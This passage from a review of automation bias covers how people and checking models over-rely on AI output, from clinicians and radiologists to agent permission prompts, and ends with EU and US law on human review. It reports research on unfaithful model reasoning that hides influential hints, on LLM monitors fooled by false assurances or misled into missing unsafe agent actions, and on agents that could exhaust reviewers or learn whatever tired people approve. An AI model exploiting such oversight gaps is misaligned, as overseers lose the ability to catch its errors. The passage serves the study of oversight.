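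The design of the logic task makes this result unsurprising. The researchers took the arguments for correct answers from a test-preparation book, then wrote arguments for the incorrect options in the same tone and at the same length, so the explanations for wrong answers were about as well written as those for right ones. The task is realistic in this respect, because language models also write fluently in support of wrong answers.

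Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong, highlighting the words behind its answer raised participants' accuracy by 5%. People found most of the model's mistakes on books easy to spot, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a few obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on the model less.

They also tried showing the case for both answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less on those reviews and questions, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the model only helps people who can find the right answer without it. Explanations written by a person did not raise accuracy either, although participants liked them. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw human-written explanations called the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those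 who saw only its confidence.

### Heatmaps and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a known fault. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each worked on two cases without a model, three with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps as explanations of the models' output.

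Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the researchers trained one biased model to predict a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which could in principle have revealed the bias.

| Change from 73.0% accuracy without a model | No heatmaps | Heatmaps |
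|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval includes a recovery of more than half the loss, so the trial does not rule out a substantial benefit. Still, clinicians given the biased model with heatmaps did much worse than clinicians given no model.

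These heatmaps reflected what drove the model's output and looked different when the model was faulty, but clinicians had to interpret them. A coloured patch over a bone shows which part of the image influenced the output, but not what feature the model detected there. To discover the fault, a doctor would have to realise that the model was inferring age from the skeleton and using it as a sign of pneumonia. It would be easier to assume that the heatmap was imprecise and go on to the next case.

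Heatmaps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, one of the better-conducted studies in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. The surgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with the model's answer, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the answer. Adding the heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

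Other research measures whether clinicians trust an explanation, but trust can be a misleading measure. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts reported more trust after seeing the heatmap in 86.7% of evaluations, while the regions they chose as important strongly matched the model's in 74.7% of cases. Trust therefore seems to have risen in some cases where the expert and the model relied on different regions. The paper also warns that even agreement between the two cannot prove that a heatmap shows how the model reached its answer.

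A study can also report a benefit from explanations because it never tests whether they lead people to accept wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave participants only correct advice, so an explanation that made them accept everything would have produced excellent results. The paper recommends testing wrong advice as well.

### Mazes and the price of checking

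Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain, so they do not follow wrong advice merely because explanations lull them into trust. If reading an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, as in many earlier experiments, people have little reason to read it carefully.

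The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path always went through a wall, and the researchers could vary how hard this error was to find.

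The drawn path measurably reduced over-reliance only on the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares. Solving a maze that size takes a long search, but checking whether a drawn line crosses a wall is much quicker. When the researchers replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right"), the benefit disappeared. The directions contained the same information, but participants had to trace them through the maze one step at a time.

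In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted any of the three wrong suggestions they were each shown. The sample is small, so the rate among people in general could be somewhat higher, but the result suggests that people rarely follow a machine's suggestion once they can plainly see that it is wrong.

Participants also followed fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. A rough calculation shows why. If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer is worth at most 10 cents per maze with the higher bonus and 0.2 cents with the lower one. At the studies' base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, participants earned those amounts in 30 seconds and in less than one second, respectively.

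A clinician has far more at stake than 50 cents, but errors may also be rarer than one in five, and other patients are waiting. Explanations are also harder to check in medicine than in the mazes, where a line through a wall is indisputably wrong and anyone can see it without training. Few explanations of a diagnosis contain an error that obvious.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

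*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) generalises from results like these, arguing that an explanation can help a person and a model do better together than either does alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper compares tasks where explanations do this to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it can take a very long search to work out whether a network's points can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match, but checking a finished colouring takes one look at each connection.

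The same kind of explanation can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. If a model answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, a reader who checks the highlight has verified the answer. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader has verified only that the review contains some praise, because the last sentence may still call the film terrible.

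Even a poor model can be useful if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine an image-recognition model that is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let people tell whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept the model's correct answers and work out the rest herself, reaching an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. This assumes that the images the model gets right are no easier for her than the others.

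Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the model's answer. In the five where it did, including the mazes, the person and the model together outperformed either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, including two of Bansal's tasks, and in those three they also did so when the person saw only the model's answer and confidence.

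A real field is unlikely to divide that neatly. After the studies had been published, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and there were only five successes. A fairer test would have people classify the explanations without knowing the results. The maze experiments are stronger evidence for the rule because the researchers varied the difficulty of checking while keeping the task the same.

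Jabbour's results fit the rule too. A heatmap can show that a model relied on the wrong part of an image, but it cannot establish what is wrong with the patient. Fok and Weld give two reasons why even exposing a model's bad reasons seldom helps. A model often reaches a wrong answer for a plausible reason, so the explanation raises no suspicion. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, so a person who rejects the answer makes a new mistake. Even if she avoids that mistake, she has to solve the problem from the beginning, so she saves no time.

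Fok and Weld make an untested prediction about people judging which of three exits is closest. They expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, but that drawing the path to only one would not, because people would still have to find the other two paths and compare them. A doctor choosing between pneumonia and heart failure faces the same problem. Evidence for pneumonia shows that it is possible, but she also needs to know how well the evidence fits heart failure.

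Some outputs cannot be verified when someone has to act on them. Today's records cannot establish whether a defendant will be rearrested next year or whether a patient will develop sepsis tonight. An explanation can still help staff check the inputs. If a sepsis alarm lists a blood pressure of 60 as its main reason and the patient is sitting up and chatting, the nurse can measure the pressure again. The new measurement may reveal a faulty reading that makes the prediction worthless, though it cannot verify that the patient will develop sepsis.

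### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Language models can write out reasons for any answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested which form of reasons helps doctors most. They asked 101 US radiologists to type free-text diagnoses for 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

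| | Model's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges in the last two columns separate cases with correct explanations from cases with incorrect ones.)

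Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the model was right. Radiologists who saw it accepted wrong diagnoses far less often than those who saw the list of five, but about as often as those who saw only a plain answer. So its advantage over the plain answer does not seem to come from helping radiologists catch errors.

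Part of the 7.2-point advantage came from the model itself, which was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a plain answer. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about nine times in ten, so one more correct case could account for up to 4.5 of those points. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for the model's correctness, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. That comparison is strict because it discards the cases in which the format could have mattered most.

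The radiologists also paid little attention to whether the explanation was correct. When the step-by-step output gave the right diagnosis, they followed it 91% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94% if it contained errors. They may have recognised the diagnosis and skimmed the rest. They could not have checked much of the explanation, which averaged 189 words, because the case descriptions averaged only 55 words and came with no patient record.

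One published example shows what checking would involve. A woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye and tumours in her liver and bones. Surgeons removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis, and she had melanoma of the eye. The list of five put another cancer, metastatic carcinoma, first because it commonly spreads to the liver, lymph nodes and bones, which is true, but melanoma would explain the same findings. The step-by-step output correctly named melanoma and gave "Pathological Confirmation" as one of its reasons. The case description mentions that surgeons took tissue but not what the laboratory found, so a careful reader would have discovered that the strongest-sounding reason for the right answer had no support.

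Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list of five diagnoses misled radiologists by seeming complete, so that they stopped thinking of diagnoses not on it. This is a problem for the idea that showing alternatives keeps people open-minded, though the effect may depend on what the list contains. Five diagnoses with a reason for each are still easier to accept than to compare, unless the reasons include the findings that would distinguish one diagnosis from another.

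### Length, doubt and sources

Readers who cannot check an explanation often judge it by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely a model's answers to test questions were to be right. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more realistic and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

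The wording of doubt also affects reliance. In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. In a hospital, expressions of doubt would have to appear mainly where the model is likely to be wrong, which depends on its calibration. If they appeared in every answer, staff would soon learn to skip them.

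In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and a different group of colleagues tested how explanations and sources affected reliance among 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as in Bansal's study. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or the explanation contradicted itself. Both results fit Fok and Weld's rule, because readers can check a source and can spot a contradiction without looking anything up. But contradictions are an unreliable safeguard, because a newer model may write more consistently without being right more often.

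### Whether written reasoning shows what produced the answer

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. A mathematician may guess a theorem and construct the proof afterwards. The proof does not describe how she got the idea, but anyone can check it. Similarly, a doctor who looks up the X-ray report does not need to know whether the report influenced the model.

Faithfulness matters much more if the doctor reads the reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer, and trusts the answer because the steps look sensible. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested such records in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They placed worked examples before a question and made A the right option in every example. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning justified A on other grounds and did not mention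 the pattern in the examples. In another version, the question included the user's opinion about which option was right, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

Newer models that reason at length before answering also leave out things that influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

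Without planted hints, the problem looks smaller. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. This is compatible with the 25% for the same model, because a test based on contradictions cannot detect a hidden influence that pushes the model consistently towards one answer.

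Jabbour and colleagues built a consistent influence of that kind into their biased models. Their heatmaps at least highlighted the bones, whereas a language model that had learned to suspect pneumonia in everyone over 80 could write a paragraph about cough, fever and white cells and never mention age. A doctor could check those findings against the chart and see whether they justify the diagnosis, but she could not conclude from the paragraph that age had played no part.

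## Ways to reduce over-reliance

Few explanations let a busy person quickly see that an answer is wrong, so researchers have looked for other ways to stop people from accepting bad advice. The oldest is to make people think about the case before they see the model's answer.

### Thinking before the answer appears

A **cognitive forcing function** is a step that interrupts a snap decision. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs this way before anyone tried the idea on AI advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 online participants. The participants saw pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested a swap and gave reasons, but for a quarter of the pictures it missed the right ingredient and suggested replacing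 a different one.

The ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately. The forcing designs required participants to give an answer they could revise after seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| Finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
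|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right over all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that participants lost to wrong suggestions. They did not noticeably raise overall accuracy, so participants probably did worse with them when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases participants found the ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and about 67% with a forcing design. If both effects stayed the same with a better AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was wrong in fewer than about one case in five. This estimate is rough because the five-point loss comes from rounded averages and may be noise.

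The benefit was also smaller for the complete answer, which included the replacement. Participants copied the AI's whole wrong suggestion 30% of the time in the ordinary designs and 26% of the time in the forcing designs, but the difference was not significant.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them most, although the forcing designs were rated significantly worse only for complexity. Their average ratings for liking and trust were only slightly lower. Participants who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Forcing helped participants who enjoy mental effort more than it helped others. In that group, the share of complete answers that were right despite a wrong suggestion rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to about 6%, which could be chance.

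Having doctors answer before they see the model's output works when they are already diagnosing a patient, but not with an alarm, which is meant to draw attention to a patient nobody is examining. It may also slightly reduce accuracy if the model is better than the doctor, as Everett and colleagues' results suggest. However, it leaves a record of unaided answers, which a hospital needs to measure over-reliance and under-reliance.

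### A warning light for each case

Staff could save their effort for doubtful cases if the screen flagged them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), reports a trial of this idea. Ihsan Qazi also led the earlier planted-error trial, with a partly different team. In the new trial, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

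Doctors in one randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The rating was shown with a traffic light and based on the average from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped.

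The traffic light is also an automated output, and people can over-rely on it too. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 recommendations are wrong, and a doctor without a light follows 12 of the 20. With the light, she follows 80% of the wrong recommendations that get a green light and 20% of those that get a red one. If the light is red for 14 of the 20, she follows about 8. If it is red for only 4, she follows about 14, which is more than without the light. On these assumptions, the light has to be red for more than a third of the wrong recommendations to reduce the number she follows.

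The errors in the trial were probably easier for the light to catch than real ones. The researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three other models were not especially likely to make the same errors. Other models are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own, and the light may then be green. A hospital can test for this by running the light on its past cases and counting how many wrong recommendations get a green light.

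A benchmark figure can mislead because it describes average performance on one set of questions. A doctor who reads "90% accurate" may expect the same accuracy for a kind of patient on whom the model performs much worse.

### Training and planted cases

Teaching people about the weaknesses of AI does not seem enough, since the doctors in the earlier trial were misled despite a 20-hour course. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which steps that force people to think carefully at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching did.

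Letting trainees experience the machine's failures may work better. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process while an automated aid diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely.

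The effect of such training may fade once people return to a system that is nearly always right. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure, which a test at the end of training would be too early to measure.

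Planted cases can give people practice at catching errors and test whether they catch them. Airport security software, for example, inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, then shows screeners whether they caught them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose the same for people who supervise AI. Anyone who missed the planted errors would get a break, a change of task or retraining.

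A hospital would need many planted errors to judge one reviewer. If she catches 10 of 20, her true detection rate could be about 30% to 70%. The planted errors also have to resemble the machine's real ones, and if they are much more common than real errors, they will make her more alert than usual. The method works for scans and records on a screen, where the hospital can reuse old cases with known outcomes. On a ward, a planted alarm would take a nurse away from patients who need care.

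To detect fading attention more easily, Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, although a reviewer may just have become faster with practice. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers may use the data to evaluate staff, and that reviewers may try to improve the measure instead of their judgement.

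### Accountability for accuracy

The earlier study of pilots found that making them answerable for their performance had no significant effect. But in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students in a flight simulation made fewer omission and commission errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

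Many workplaces in effect pressure people to agree with a model. If a nurse has to write a justification when she dismisses an alarm but not when she accepts one, accepting is easier and safer for her. The hospital can correct this by auditing random samples of accepted and dismissed alarms at the same rate and comparing both with what happened to the patients. It should also give missed cases and false alarms the same relative weight as when it set the alarm threshold, because a nurse who answers only for missed cases will accept every alarm.

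Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer should not benefit if the output is approved, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage careful review. The drawback is that careful reviewers get through fewer cases.

### What a second reader is worth

In double reading, which is standard in Swedish breast screening, two people judge every case separately. If each misses 10% of cancers and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

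Two readers' errors are seldom independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cancers are faint, and that each reader misses 64% of the faint ones and 4% of the others. Each reader then misses 100 cancers, or 10%. Even if neither sees the other's answer, both miss about 41 of the faint cancers and one or two of the others. Together they miss 4.2% of all the cancers, over four times the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

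In general, if two checkers each miss a share m of the cases, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m at 10%, the pair misses 1% if ρ is 0, 2.8% if it is 0.2, and 5.5% if it is 0.5. If ρ is 1, the second checker catches nothing that the first one missed.

Two readers' errors become more correlated when the second sees the first's answer. Suppose their errors would otherwise be unrelated, but the second reader accepts half of the first's all-clears without looking. The second then misses more than half of the cancers the first missed, and together they miss 5.5% of all cancers.

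Double reading roughly doubles the work, and it can add false alarms. In the invented hospital, 9,700 patients don't have the illness. If each checker wrongly flags 10% of them, and the checkers' errors are unrelated, acting on either flag raises false alarms from 970 with one checker to 1,843 with two. Many screening programmes therefore settle disagreements through a third reader or a discussion.

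A second checker helps more if she has different evidence, such as what a nurse sees at the bedside. A hospital can measure how much a pair of checkers helps by giving both the same cases with known outcomes and counting the cases both miss.

### A second model as the checker

Using a second language model to check a tool's output is inexpensive, but the model may simply accept that output. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this on 916 pairs of computer code functions. Each pair consisted of a function with a security flaw and the same function after a programmer had fixed it. Eleven configurations of language models from four companies judged whether functions were vulnerable. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it.

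The researchers falsified some of the notes, adding either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. One model, deepseek-chat, detected 75% of the flaws with true notes but only 64% with false assurances. In a follow-up with seven other models, false assurances significantly lowered detection in four, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

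False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. They raised the share of fixed functions that deepseek-chat classified correctly from 67% to 79%. A false alarm led the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it then found, while an assurance usually ended the search. The model's answers contradicted false alarms 80% of the time and false assurances 28% of the time, though the count probably missed some cases of each.

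The main problem was that the model did not check the assurances, even though it could. A nurse who becomes less watchful because no alarm has sounded makes a similar error. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

Remedies designed for people worked unevenly on models. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions but only 7 on new ones, a gain that could be due to chance. Asking the model for a verdict before it saw the notes raised accuracy by about 5 points. The best method verified every claim in a separate step, then showed the model which claims the code contradicted. In a test planned in advance on unseen functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. Another model's accuracy rose from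 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant.

Separate verification requires additional calls to the model and something to verify the claims against. Code shows whether a check is present, but a patient's notes may not settle whether she has sepsis, so a second model that reads the same notes would probably help less. The second model should at least form its own answer without seeing the first model's answer.

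### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Many agents ask the user to approve risky steps, so the user has to check dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this rate does not prove carelessness. But many users have stopped reading at least some prompts, since 62% have at some point turned approvals off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and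 experienced users do so more often.

Anthropic also ran a planted-error test. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users, because they were not working on their own code and knew they were in a study. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with a model that checks each action. That model blocked 89% of the same commands.

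The results also show that a second checker can add little. The model let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only 6 of them. The testers would have stopped about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the model's. Together, the model and the testers would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the model alone.

The checking model does less well on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. Anthropic says the system is no substitute for careful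 human review where mistakes could damage critical infrastructure.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents wear down the people who supervise them. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging steps that arrive faster than they can read them. Approving becomes a habit, and users get less practice at the work they are supposed to check. If developers then train agents on these approvals as a sign of success, the agents may learn to produce whatever tired people approve most easily.

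The fall from 17% to 5% supports the claim about attention, at least within a session, but it does not show a lasting loss of skill. For that, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other uses of AI and on users' own accounts. The training loop is a plausible risk, but they have not demonstrated it. Attackers may exploit tired reviewers sooner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to exhaust reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

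Mitchell and colleagues propose asking for approval only where a decision needs human judgement, and grouping related steps so that users can review them together. They also want users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, take enforced breaks, and share long tasks with colleagues. For consequential actions, a second person could review the decision. The paper does not test these proposals, but Anthropic's figures offer some support for grouping. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they are concerned about safety, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans.

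Filtering would also make each prompt more worth reading. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, and a model blocks 83% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the rest, as Anthropic's earlier version did in tests. It would stop about 8 dangerous actions and 40 safe ones. If a person reviewed only these, about one in six would be dangerous, instead of one in a thousand. But about two dangerous actions would go ahead unreviewed.

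## What the law asks of human review and validation

The company behind a coding agent can choose which of the agent's actions need a person's approval. For decisions about loans, jobs, arrests and medical treatment, the law sometimes requires human review, a declared level of accuracy, or both.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. The safeguards must then include at least the person's right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision.

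The word "solely" seems to leave two ways around the rule. A company that only calculates scores can claim it makes no decisions, and a company that does make decisions can have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely ruled out the first in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved.

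A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumers whose scores were too low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get the explanation the GDPR requires, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Scoring that lenders draw strongly on is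 therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same score might be only advice if lenders seriously weighed it against other evidence. The Court thus looked at how people use an output rather than what its maker calls it. This is sensible because a police lead can easily turn into an arrest.

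How often people follow a model's output is a poor measure of how well they review it. If a score is nearly always right, a careful loan officer who reads every file will still refuse nearly everyone with a low score. An officer who reads nothing and overturns every fifth refusal at random will look more independent but make worse decisions. To tell the two apart, a court would need to know what each officer looked at and whether anything in it could have changed the result.

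California's 2026 law against firing decisions made by AI alone raises the same problem, because an employer can add a manager who approves whatever the software recommends. An earlier California bill, SB 7, would have required a human reviewer to gather and consider other relevant information when an employer relied mainly on software to fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

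### Accuracy and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has further rules for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, policing and medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their lifecycle. The provider, usually the developer, must state in the instructions the level of accuracy and the metrics used. The article sets no minimum level and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

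A buyer can check a declared accuracy figure, but it may not hold on the buyer's own cases. Even if the invented hospital's alarm had the sensitivity and specificity its supplier declared, its PPV would vary widely between wards. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to follow the instructions, monitor the system and make sure any input data they control suit its purpose. They must suspend use if they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not expressly require a test on local cases before the system goes live.

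Organisations also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for some of the checks described earlier. In breast screening, a woman's missed cancer may not be found for two years, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not find out what the software had returned for her.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn in use to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. But a model that does not learn in use can cause similar damage. In the radiotherapy example, the cancer centre's fixed model changed who received treatment, and the resulting deaths made the model look more accurate.

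Article 14 covers human oversight. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. It must also enable them to stay aware of the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too heavily, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

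Awareness is a weak safeguard, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors. The duty to support overseers could do more if regulators interpret it to include enough time and access to independent evidence, though the two articles mention neither. The articles also don't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. An organisation could meet the wording with an on-screen warning, a training course and an override button, even if nobody uses the button.

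None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, which cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules for high-risk systems take effect on two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.
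- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to help them learn about it.

### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd or in recorded footage. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

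How much the second person adds depends on how "separately" the two work, because two people who compare the same two similar faces will often make the same mistake. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two to be the system's operator. The operator may already have seen the similarity score, and if the second verifier learns the operator's opinion, the two checks will be even less independent.

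Police may not have to follow the rule, because it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these fields can lead to someone being detained. Article 26 gives some protection by forbidding police to take any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a search of recorded material. How much protection it gives depends largely on what "solely" means, as with Article 22 of the GDPR. An officer's glance at two photographs would add little evidence, even if a court accepted it as a second basis for an arrest.

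### Medical software a clinician can check

Under US law, whether FDA regulates decision-support software depends partly on whether a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts such software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work with medical information, and it must support or advise a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

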